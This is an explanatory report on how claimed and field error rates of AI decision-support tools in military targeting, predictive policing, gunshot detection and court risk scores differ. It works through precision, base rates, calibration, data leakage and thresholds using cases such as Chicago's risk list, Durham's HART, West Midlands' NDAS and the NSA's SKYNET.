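# Claimed and field error rates of AI decision-support tools in war, policing and the courts

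## What the tools do and what an error rate measures

A decision-support tool is software that flags, scores or ranks cases for a person who decides what to do about them. Armed forces use such tools to find targets, police forces to decide where to patrol and whom to stop, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A flag is any output that singles out a person, place, object or sound for action.

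Makers and users of these tools often quote an accuracy or error rate. Even when reported honestly, the claimed figure can differ greatly from the field error rate, which is how often the tool is wrong in use. Some of the difference comes from changed conditions and some from how the rate is calculated, because "wrong" has several meanings and each gives a different number for the same tool.

### The kinds of tool

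Target identification tools search sensor and intelligence data for things or people to attack. In the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says analysts check the labels and a user can order the strike from the same screen. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli tools: Lavender, which gives individuals a risk score from phone, messaging and social-media data, and its companion Gospel, which picks out buildings and infrastructure. Israel says a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action. If human review fails to catch a wrongly flagged target, the strike can kill civilians, while a missed target leaves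 an enemy free to attack.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* divides crime forecasts into those about places and those about people. The law professor Andrew Ferguson described an early place-based tool at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). It marked squares of 500 by 500 feet on a map and advised police to patrol them or park a car there. When such a tool wrongly flags a square, it wastes patrol hours. It may also harm residents, since Ferguson reported a concern that forecasts would be used to justify more police stops. A miss leaves a street without a patrol when a crime happens there.

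The best-documented forecast about people comes from Chicago, where police began in 2012 to score residents on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Police used the scores to help decide whom to refer to social services, but according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), people notified of a referral may also have faced harsher charges at their next arrest. Gunshot victims whom police had never arrested had no score, so they could not be referred this way. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019, but individuals are still flagged elsewhere. A 404 Media investigation, quoted in Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* in September 2026, found that US Border Patrol units analyse people's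 financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull drivers over.

Gunshot detection systems use microphones across a city to pick up loud bangs and locate their sources. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, software in New York classifies each sound, and a vendor employee then confirms or changes the classification in a review designed to take less than 60 seconds. Police receive the alert and send officers. If the sound was a firework or a backfiring exhaust, armed officers arrive expecting a shooter. A wounded person may lie without help if the system misses real gunfire and nobody reports it.

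Face matching compares a photograph or live camera image with stored faces and returns the closest ones. A police officer then decides whether to stop or arrest the person. In April 2026, the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* announced live facial recognition, extra patrols and knife-detecting arches for the streets with the most knife crime. Clearview AI has offered its face search to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues think its likely uses there include screening people at checkpoints and identifying the dead or possible enemy combatants, but they describe its overall reliability as unclear. A false match can put the wrong person in a cell, or lead to worse harm at a military checkpoint, while a missed match can let a wanted person pass unnoticed.

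Risk scores estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will miss a court date, break the conditions of release or offend again. Judges see them when setting bail or a sentence, parole boards when considering release, and probation services when deciding how to supervise someone. The best-known American examples are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. Most of these instruments use older statistical methods. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning among them, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A false flag can keep someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, and a miss can lead to the release of someone who goes on to hurt another person.

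### One tool, four figures

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 cases, of which 100 really are what it looks for. It flags 150 of them. Sorting every case by what the tool did and by what was true gives a two-by-two table:

| | Really a target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these cells:

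- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right: (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 87%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 60 / 150 = 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the tool flags anyway: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- The miss rate is the share of real targets that the tool fails to flag: 40 / 100 = 40%.

A vendor and a critic could both quote the table truthfully, the vendor advertising 87% accuracy or a false positive rate of only 10%, and the critic answering that six in ten flags are wrong and that the tool misses four in ten targets. These figures differ because each divides by a different total, and the right total depends on who is asking. Someone the tool has just flagged needs to know its precision. Someone who isn't a target and is about to pass a camera needs to know the false positive rate.

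Accuracy is the least informative of the four measures when targets are uncommon. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about all 900 non-targets here and would score 90%, three points better than the tool in the table, but would find no targets. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. The share of real targets among all screened cases is the base rate. When the base rate falls, so does precision, even if the tool stays the same.

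Figures from a real tool vary in much the same way. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) analyses public COMPAS data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, 17.3% of whom were recorded as having committed a violent reoffence. The "high risk" flag for violence had a false positive rate of 9.2% and a precision of 47%, and it missed about 60% of those who did reoffend violently. Those numbers imply an accuracy of roughly 82%, slightly below the 83% or so that would have come from flagging nobody.

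An early version of Chicago's list is a more extreme case. It held 426 people whom a model ranked as most at risk of becoming homicide victims. Over the following year, 405 people died by homicide in the city and only 3 of them were on the list, a miss rate above 99%, according to slides published by the National Academies. A list of 426 names in a city of millions could never have included most victims of such a widely spread crime. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) also reports that police referred the people on the list to local commanders for a preventive intervention. If this prevented any deaths, the list would look less accurate than it was, but that would not explain why the other 402 victims were missing from it.

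A claimed figure is hard to use when its source does not name the measure. West Midlands Police in England uses a model to forecast where young people will commit knife crime. The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* (2024) repeats the force's statement that the model is on average "38% more accurate" than a traditional hot-spot approach. If this meant accuracy in the sense above, the older approach could have been right at most about 72% of the time, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. That seems unlikely for a method whose correct forecast is usually "no knife crime here this month". The figure could also describe a rise in precision from 40% to 55%, or many other changes. The force says it assesses each run for accuracy and sensitivity (the share of real cases caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate) and counts the cost of patrolling places that the model flagged wrongly.

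Evaluators calculate all of these measures by comparing each output with a label, meaning the recorded outcome, which they treat as the truth about the case. A label such as "rearrested" or "militant" can itself be wrong or disputed.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most tools first produce a score, such as a 65% chance of rearrest, and flag a case if its score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes every figure in the table, even though the model stays the same. With a higher threshold, the tool above might flag only 50 cases, 30 of them real targets. Precision would rise from 40% to 60% and accuracy from 87% to 91%, but the tool would miss 70 of the 100 targets instead of 40. A lower threshold catches more targets but produces more false flags. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, which seems right because data cannot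 determine how many people a court should jail needlessly to prevent one assault.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a systematic review from 2025, defines it as the probability that the model gives a violent person a higher score than a non-violent one. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial instruments, which means that the scores put roughly three in ten pairs of true and false cases in the wrong order.

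AUC describes only the order of a tool's scores. An AUC of 0.73 therefore does not mean that the tool is right 73% of the time, and it does not show how often a flag is right or whether a stated risk of 60% is accurate.

That second property is calibration, the agreement between stated risks and how often the outcome happens. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Take 1,000 defendants in three bands:

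- The tool gives 100 people a 90% risk of rearrest, and police rearrest 30 of them, or 30%.
- It gives 300 people a 60% risk, and police rearrest 30, or 10%.
- It gives 600 people a 30% risk, and police rearrest 12, or 2%.

The tool ranks the bands correctly, since the rearrest rate is higher in each band than in the one below. Counting ties as half, its AUC is about 0.78, better than any of the six pretrial instruments. But the stated risks are far too high. A judge who believed them would expect 450 rearrests among the thousand people, and there were 72. Relabelling the bands as 30%, 10% and 2% would make the tool perfectly calibrated on these data and leave its AUC at 0.78. Its precision would still be 30% if it flags only the top band and 15% if it flags the top two, because the same people would be flagged. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves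 the trade-off between catches and false flags unchanged.

A tool can also fail in the opposite way. If it gave every one of the thousand a risk of 7.2%, it would be well calibrated on average but would not help tell them apart. Readers therefore need both measures, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of court instruments report calibration.

### Model error, flag error and decision error

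Even a fully specified error rate does not show whether the model, the flag or the decision was wrong. Model error is how often the software's output disagrees with the labels in a set of test data, usually past cases that the developers held back from training. Claimed figures often measure model error because developers can compute it before anyone uses the tool.

Flag error is how often the alerts, boxes or "high risk" marks that reach users are wrong in the field. It can be higher than model error, for instance because the data are out of date. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the city's scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019, so by the end officers were using forecasts more than two years old. Flag error can also be lower than model error, for instance when people check the model's output first. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*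 describes staff who confirm that a sound is gunfire before police receive an alert, so the classifier's error rate would not describe the error rate of the alerts. Flag error is harder to measure than model error because somebody must find out what really happened at each place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that the exact error rate of gunshot detection can be difficult to establish in real-life use.

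Decision error is how often the person acts wrongly after seeing a flag or no flag. Suppose a reviewer rejects 45 of the 90 wrong flags in the table, but also 10 of the 60 right ones. Of the 95 flags that remain and lead to action, 53% are right, up from 40%, but the share of targets missed also rises, from 40% to 50%. A reviewer who approved every flag would leave both figures unchanged.

Two cases in Chicago show that the accuracy of an alert is separate from how well police respond to it. In January 2024 officers were answering a ShotSpotter alert when one of them heard a loud bang and fired towards a boy. The city's police oversight agency said that nobody had shot at the police and that the bang came from fireworks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). The Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago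 for the time being, dispute continues* (2024) reports that fireworks had probably set off the alert as well. A count of false alerts would include that alert but not the officer's shot. In May 2023 the system correctly detected gunfire, which any accuracy figure would count as a success, but it was a busy night and officers took more than half an hour to arrive. They found Areanah Preston, an off-duty colleague, fatally shot outside her home.

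Another source of the gap in court is that judges weigh things no risk score predicts, such as deterrence and just punishment, so a sentence that departs from the score is not necessarily a mistake about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore distinguish the tool's prediction, the judge's own prediction and the final decision. They point out that a tool may forecast better than judges without improving their decisions.

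Military users rely on the same distinction when they defend their tools. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. If so, an object the software misidentifies is not struck unless a person approves the strike. But his statement does not include an error rate for those human decisions, and CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Experiments can measure how people respond to such advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave participants help from either an algorithm or a human analyst in a hypothetical target identification task. Such results bear on decision error, and a test of the vision model would not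 replace them.

### The order in which to check a claimed figure

To judge a claimed figure, a reader first needs to know which measure its maker used, on which cases and at which threshold. The reader then needs the base rate in the field to work out, from the false positive rate and the miss rate, the precision that users will see. The labels also need checking, because a tool can agree perfectly with a record that is wrong. Where this information is missing or doubtful, only an audit of the tool in use can measure the field error rate.

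The rest of this report applies these steps to the evidence on military targeting, then on crime forecasts, gunshot alerts and face matches, and then on risk scores. It then takes up the separate question of whether human review lowers the error rate, and finally who has the access and authority to check any of these numbers.

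## Finding out how a claimed figure was produced

Two tools that are both "90% accurate" may have nothing in common except the number. One developer may have tested a model on old police records, while another counted how rarely customers complained. Seven questions help to trace a figure to its origin:

1. Which measure is it: accuracy, precision, miss rate, AUC or something else?
2. What counts as one case? It could be a person, an arrest, or a map square in a given week. If it is an arrest, someone arrested five times counts five times.
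3. On which cases did the testers run the tool, from which place and years, and which did they leave out?
4. Who chose those cases and did the scoring?
5. What did the testers mark the output against: an arrest, a conviction, a reviewer's opinion?
6. At which threshold did the tool flag a case?
7. Which version of the software did they test, and is it the one in use?

Even specialists can fail to make clear what a percentage is a share of. The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project led by West Midlands Police in England and funded by the Home Office, built a tool that searches police records for signs of modern slavery. In West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a record published by the region's Police and Crime Commissioner, a committee member asked whether a figure of 60.6% meant that the tool would overlook many cases. The developers replied that 60.6% was the recall,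 meaning the share of true cases found, and that the cases not identified came to 17.02%. But a tool that finds 60.6% of true cases misses 39.4% of them, so the 17.02% must be a share of some other total, perhaps all the records tested.

### Where figures come from

Many figures come from testing a model on cases held out of its training data. If developers try many models and keep the one that scores best on those cases, part of its lead is due to luck. The held-out cases also usually come from the same places and years as the training cases, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions.

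A retrospective forecast comes closer to real use. The developers train the model on data up to some date and then forecast a later period whose outcomes they already know. They can still adjust the model after seeing the results, and police databases contain entries that officers added or corrected afterwards. A live trial, such as the one of the crime-forecasting product PredPol, avoids both problems because the forecasts are made before the crimes happen.

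Some figures, such as the 90% reported for Lavender, come from people checking a sample by hand. If they check only the cases the tool flagged, they can estimate its precision but not how many cases it missed. Reviewers who can see the tool's answer may also agree with it too readily.

Other figures involve less checking. A vendor can count the errors that customers report and treat every other alert as correct, which is how the 97% quoted for gunshot detection was produced. A contract target is only a promise to reach a given rate, using the contract's own definition of an error. In a staged exercise, the organisers know what every target is, but they also choose the targets, the terrain and the weather. This matters when interpreting test results for Maven.

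### Data leakage

Data leakage can make a tool look more accurate in tests on past data than it will be in use. It happens when the model is trained on information from the test cases or from after the forecast date.

Suppose developers want to predict whom police will charge with a knife offence within two years of a forecast date. For each of 1,000 people, they count the intelligence reports that mention a knife, but they use today's database instead of reconstructing it as it stood on the forecast date. Police charged 20 of the 1,000 in those two years, and 18 of those 20 have such a report, mostly because officers wrote one after the offence. Ten of the other 980 also have one. A model that flags everyone with a report is right about 18 of the 28 people it flags, a precision of 64%. On the forecast date, only 4 of the 20 had a report. If the same 10 others already had one, the model would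 have been right about 4 of 14 people, or 29%.

Testing on a later year would not expose this mistake if the developers built that year's data in the same way. Someone has to check when each piece of information entered the database.

### The Chicago crime model

In 2022 Victor Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts crime a week ahead in city tiles about 1,000 feet across. News reports called it 90% accurate. The researchers had reported a mean AUC of about 90%, which is not the share of forecasts that were correct.

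A model with a high AUC can still have low precision. If a recorded crime occurs in 5% of tile-weeks (one tile in one week), a model with an AUC of 0.90 might catch 70% of those at a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 tile-weeks, it would then raise 35 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, a precision of 27%. Its accuracy would be 89%, while never forecasting any crime would be 95% accurate.

What an AUC measures also depends on whether it was pooled over a whole city or calculated within each tile. A model can get a high pooled AUC by ranking busy blocks above quiet ones, which patrol officers can do already. Within a tile, it has to pick the right week, which is harder. The word "mean" suggests that the researchers averaged many separate AUCs, and an average can hide tiles where the forecasts were poor.

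According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), the researchers wanted to study how policing and crime affect each other, and did not present the model mainly as a patrol tool. They reported signs that police favour wealthier neighbourhoods, and suggested reallocating patrols according to need. No police department had deployed the model by then, so there was no field error rate to compare with the 90% figure.

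### The Most Serious Violence tool

NDAS also tried to predict which individuals would commit serious violence. This tool is separate from the West Midlands knife-crime forecast described earlier, which concerns places. The developers' first account of the tool for individuals was fairly complete. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) states that the measure was precision and the unit was a person already known to the police. The label was a charge, within 24 months, for a first offence of most serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers trained the model on data from before 2014, tested it on 2015 and 2016, and set the cut-off to keep precision at 50% or more. They reported precision of 54% for West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire.

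They considered the wrong flags justified because impulsive behaviour and police intervention make crime impossible to predict fully, and they called the tool nearly ready for use. A slide presentation from the same month, West Midlands PCC's *NDAS An overview* (2019), omits much of this detail. It gives only "73% precision rate" and a line about predicting first-time knife or firearms offences.

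Four months later, while preparing the tool for use, the team found a coding error in the definition of the training dataset, and the earlier figures no longer held. West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020) reports that the available data did not allow the team to pick out future first-time offenders "with any degree of precision". The submission does not explain the error further. It may have been leakage, but other mistakes would also fit the description.

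Neither a test of the tool on later years nor an internal review by the project's delivery partner had caught the error.

By July the team had fixed the code and changed what the model predicted. West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020) describes a version that predicts any offence of most serious violence, with or without a weapon, including by people who have committed one before. This raised precision, but not to the level first claimed. The team suggested that police could list 2,000 people, of whom at least 600 would offend within two years. Picking at random from the roughly 400,000 people in the data would be right 1.9% of the time, so a precision of 30% is about 16 times better. Up to 1,400 people on the list would still be wrongly flagged. Since 1.9% of 400,000 is 7,600 people, a list with 600 offenders would also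 miss about 92% of them.

The team also compared the tool with a police method for choosing people for knife-crime prevention. In a reconstruction from past data, the police method selected 65 people, 24 of whom (37%) went on to commit serious violence. The tool rated 29 of the 65 as elevated risk, and 13 of those 29 (45%) went on to commit serious violence. Selecting only the 29 would raise precision but miss 11 of the 24 future offenders. The developers called these results preliminary and said that officers would have to justify any action themselves.

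The ethics committee unanimously advised rejecting the project. According to its minutes (West Midlands PCC, 2020), it lacked information on how the model improved existing decisions, why the model's accuracy was sufficient and what would protect young people from unjust interventions. A later West Midlands PCC paper (2022) lists the work as paused.

### Durham's custody tool

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) predicted whether an arrested person would commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk) in the next two years. It combined 509 decision trees, each of which voted for one risk level. Its developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012.

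Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, compared the model's first accuracy estimate with a retrospective forecast for 14,882 custody events from 2013. The first estimate came from "out-of-bag" cases, which the software leaves out when it builds a particular tree.

| | First estimate (2008–2012) | Test on 2013 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were right | 68.5% | 62.8% |
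| High-risk forecasts that were right | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Serious reoffenders rated high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| Low-risk forecasts that were right | 75.6% | 78.6% |

Urwin expected some decline and noted that recorded violence and sexual offences had risen. Leakage may also have made the first estimate too favourable. Because each case was a custody event, a tree could be trained on one arrest and tested on another arrest of the same person. Urwin cautions that out-of-bag cases are not truly independent.

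The 2013 cases were new to the model, but its testers were insiders. Urwin was Durham's head of criminal justice, and the thesis supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes, had built HART with the force. Barnes's code also generated both datasets. Urwin takes this to mean they were equally clean, but a mistake in that code, like the one in the Most Serious Violence tool, could have affected both.

BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88%. By HART's own definitions, the figures were much lower, at 79% and 34%. Urwin's tables suggest where the BBC's numbers came from. Only 2.4% of people rated low risk went on to commit a serious offence, so about 98% did not. Of those rated high risk, 12% had no new offence at all, so 88% had a new offence of some kind. Rating everybody low risk would have scored 88%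 on the measure that produced the 98%, because 88% of all the 2013 custody events led to no serious offence.

The developers defended their emphasis. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, which does give the overall accuracy of about 63%, Urwin says that "not all errors are equal" and that the worst is to rate a dangerous person low risk. The developers deliberately accepted more false alarms to avoid that error. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it does not mean that high-risk forecasts are right 88% of the time.

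Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that in a later study of people arrested in 2016 and 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. Barnes argued that HART did noticeably better than officers on some measures and applied the same rules to everyone, but that it should never replace human judgement. Thompson says Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it updated and properly overseen. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* gives 2021 as the year its use ended.

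### A complete accuracy statement

The West Midlands committee asked for accuracy in plain counts: out of N people, the tool will identify X, of whom Y will be wrong, and it will miss Z. A complete statement would add the answers to the seven questions. For HART's 2013 test, it might read as follows:

Durham's head of criminal justice, supervised by the tool's co-developer, tested the version of HART built on 2008–2012 data. The test covered all 14,882 custody events in Durham in 2013, and some people appear more than once. HART rated 2,752 events high risk, meaning that high risk received more of its 509 votes than any other rating. Police arrested the person for a serious offence within two years in 931 of these cases and did not in the other 1,821. They also made such an arrest in 834 cases that HART had rated lower. Arrests counted whether or not they led to a conviction.

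The statement should also include a margin of error. The margin for HART's 34% precision is roughly two percentage points either way, or somewhat more because of the repeat arrests. The margin for the 13 out of 29 people in the Most Serious Violence comparison is about 18 points, wide enough to include the 37% that the police method achieved without the tool.

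## Working out the error rate at the base rate in the field

The easiest way to work out a tool's precision from its miss rate, false positive rate and base rate is to count cases.

### From counting to a formula

Suppose a tool that flags 90% of real targets and 1% of non-targets is run on 100,000 people. If 1% of them are real targets, the tool correctly flags 900 people and wrongly flags 990, so 48% of its 1,890 flags are right. If only 0.1% are real targets, the correct flags drop to 90, but the wrong flags hardly change, rising to 999, because nearly everyone was already a non-target. About 8% of the flags are then right.

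| Base rate | Real targets | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 99.0% |

The formula does the same count with shares instead of people. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

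The numerator is the share of all cases that the tool flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. When true cases are very rare, precision is roughly *b*(1 − *m*)/*f*. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this approximation to show why precision falls towards zero. It follows from the full formula that if the base rate is low and the false positive rate is equally high, about half the flags are wrong even if the tool misses nothing. People often neglect the base rate and read "1% false positives" as "99% of flags are right". Where error rates differ between groups, as they do for some risk scores, each group needs its own calculation.

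Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on financial data, where official records show which flags were right. Their detector treated sudden price moves as signs of an economic announcement. On the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, when every case was a real announcement, all 126 flags were right. On the first Friday of each month, the base rate was 82% and precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, the base rate was 10.5% and precision fell to 18%. The formula predicted 17.7% for this wider set, whereas averaging the two earlier results would have given about 95%. The detector's false positive rate was high, at about 36%, but the test on meeting dates could not have revealed this because it included no false cases.

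### The accuracy of flagging nobody

At a base rate of 1%, flagging nobody would be 99% accurate, while the tool in the table is 98.9% accurate even though it finds 900 targets. Accuracy rises slightly down the table as precision falls sharply.

The violence flag in the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial score, has the same problem. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) report that in the data behind the tool, 92% of the people it flagged were not arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial, compared with 98% of those it did not flag. They conclude that the most accurate possible tool would predict that nobody would be violent.

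This objection is correct, but it applies equally to almost any forecast of a rare event. Police arrested 8% of flagged people for violence, compared with 2% of the others, so the flag does contain information. The researchers' worry about how judges read the flag seems stronger, because a judge who sees the word "violence" and no percentage may imagine a risk well above 8%. Such arrests are rare in general. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, 2019) reports that Washington, D.C. releases 94% of people accused of a crime, and that police arrest only 2% of them for a violent crime while they are on release.

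### SKYNET

In June 2012 analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented a program that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked their slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), which became public in 2015. The program scored about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) on 80 features of how their users called and travelled.

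The analysts had seven known courier phones. They held out each one in turn, trained a model on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one held out. At a threshold where it missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of a test set of 100,000. Applied to 55 million phones, that rate would give 99,000 false flags. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) both reported that figure. Adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" cut the false positive rate to 0.008% at the same miss rate, which would give about 4,400 false flags among the 55 million phones.

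The slides do not estimate how many of the phones belonged to couriers, so precision can only be worked out for assumed numbers:

| Assumed courier phones | Found at a 50% miss rate | Precision at 0.18% false positives | Precision at 0.008% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even at the lower false positive rate, most flags would be wrong unless there were more than about 8,800 courier phones, which seems like a lot for a small group of leaders in hiding.

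Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train and test with. Popular Science also quotes him as saying that the assessment would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested on the same records. The analysts avoided this for the seven couriers by holding each one out of the training data when they tested on it. The slides are less clear about whether the random phones used in testing were separate from those used in training. If they overlapped, the actual false positive rate could be higher than reported.

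With only seven courier phones, finding three or four is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The 0.008% is also uncertain, since it corresponds to only eight phones in 100,000. Allowing for chance alone, the true number of false flags could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

The defence of SKYNET is that it probably did not select targets alone. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that analysts and commanders used such output as one source among several. Another NSA presentation titled *SKYNET*, which The Intercept published in 2015, supports this. It lists the courier model as one of many analyses and calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the results.

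On this view, a hypothetical threshold would produce a list of 99,000, but nobody need ever have worked through it. The analysts looked at the top 500 phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of these, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random 500, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". But 21 in 500 is not the precision either. The expected 0.64 implies that the NSA was monitoring about one phone in 800, far too many for all of them to belong to couriers, and some unmonitored phones in the top 500 may have belonged to couriers nobody had yet found.

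One example of a possible lead is the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied in The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015). He already had a watch-list number, so suspicion of him probably did not begin with the program. Still, a reporter who interviews al-Qaeda leaders might well have travel and calling patterns similar to those of their couriers.

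How reassuring the defence is depends on what the NSA did with its leads, which the agency declined to tell The Intercept. Its former director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but his remark does not show that anyone used this program's output for a strike.

### Test sets with too many true cases

Developers often test a tool on equal numbers of true and false cases, with good reason. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one true case, too few to measure a miss rate. But the precision from such a test overstates the precision in the field, where true cases are rarer. With 100 true and 100 false cases, the tool in the first table would make 90 correct flags and one wrong one, a precision of 99%. In a population with a base rate of 0.1%, its precision is 8%. *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that test sets with an unrealistic share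 of malicious programs inflate the precision of malware detectors in the same way.

If the developers state what share of the test set is true cases, a reader can work out the tool's precision at the base rate in the field. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that finds 90% of true cases, with a precision of 90%, on a test set that is 80% true cases. Out of 100 test cases, it flags 72 of the 80 true ones. For 90% of its flags to be right, it must also flag 8 of the other 20, so its false positive rate is 40%. In a population where only 20% are true cases, it would make 18 right flags and 32 wrong ones per 100 people, and its precision would be 36%.

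This correction assumes that the miss rate and false positive rate are the same in the field as in the test. *AI4X Roadmap* notes that this holds only if the mix of cases stays similar. A test can contain false cases that are unusually easy to reject. The NSA analysts had this problem with an early, simpler version of their courier model. In initial experiments, its miss and false positive rates were equal, at between 10% and 20%. It did much worse when they tested it against phones seen in Pakistan that had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan, which were presumably harder to tell apart from the couriers' phones.

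### Lowering the threshold to get a longer list

A police force with room for more names, or a commander who wants more targets, can get them by lowering the threshold. Suppose the tool in the first table has three possible settings, and screens 100,000 people at a base rate of 1%:

| Threshold | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 99 | 500 | 83% |
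| Medium | 900 | 990 | 100 | 48% |
| Low | 950 | 4,950 | 50 | 16% |

Going from the medium to the low setting adds 4,010 names, of which only 50 (1.2%) are real targets. That share is hardly higher than in the population at large. The average precision of the whole list obscures this because names near the top are more often real targets. The NSA's ranking showed a similar but less steep decline. Six of its top 100 phones were already being monitored, but only 15 of the next 400.

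Raising the threshold for a flag makes a tool miss more real cases and may still leave too many false alarms. The security writer Bruce Schneier imagined a system that looks for ten terrorist plots a year in an enormous amount of data. Even with a false positive rate of 0.0001%, police would have 2,750 false alarms a day to investigate, and a setting that strict would probably miss some of the ten plots.

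The base rate should therefore influence the choice of threshold and even of tool. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector's precision was 57% and the ensemble's was 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher. The paper advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

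### When the base rate changes after deployment

The base rate can also change once a tool is in use. Crime may fall, or a police force may take a tool it developed for people already under investigation and run it on everyone in a database. If the base rate drops from 1% to 0.2%, the tool in the first table makes 180 right flags per 100,000 people instead of 900, and its precision falls from 48% to 15%. Its users may not notice, because the total number of flags falls by only 38%, from 1,890 to 1,178, and wrong flags look the same as right ones. If the base rate rises, precision improves, but the tool misses more targets. At 5%, it would miss 500 per 100,000 people instead of 100.

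The risks a tool states for individuals will also be wrong if the base rate in the field differs from the one used to calibrate it. Suppose developers calibrate a score on a population where 10% of people are true cases, and an agency uses it where 1% are. The odds of being a true case were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 99, which is one-eleventh as high. A person with a stated risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should therefore have odds of 1 to 11, a risk of about 8%. This calculation assumes that only the proportions of true and false cases have changed, and that each group looks the same as before.

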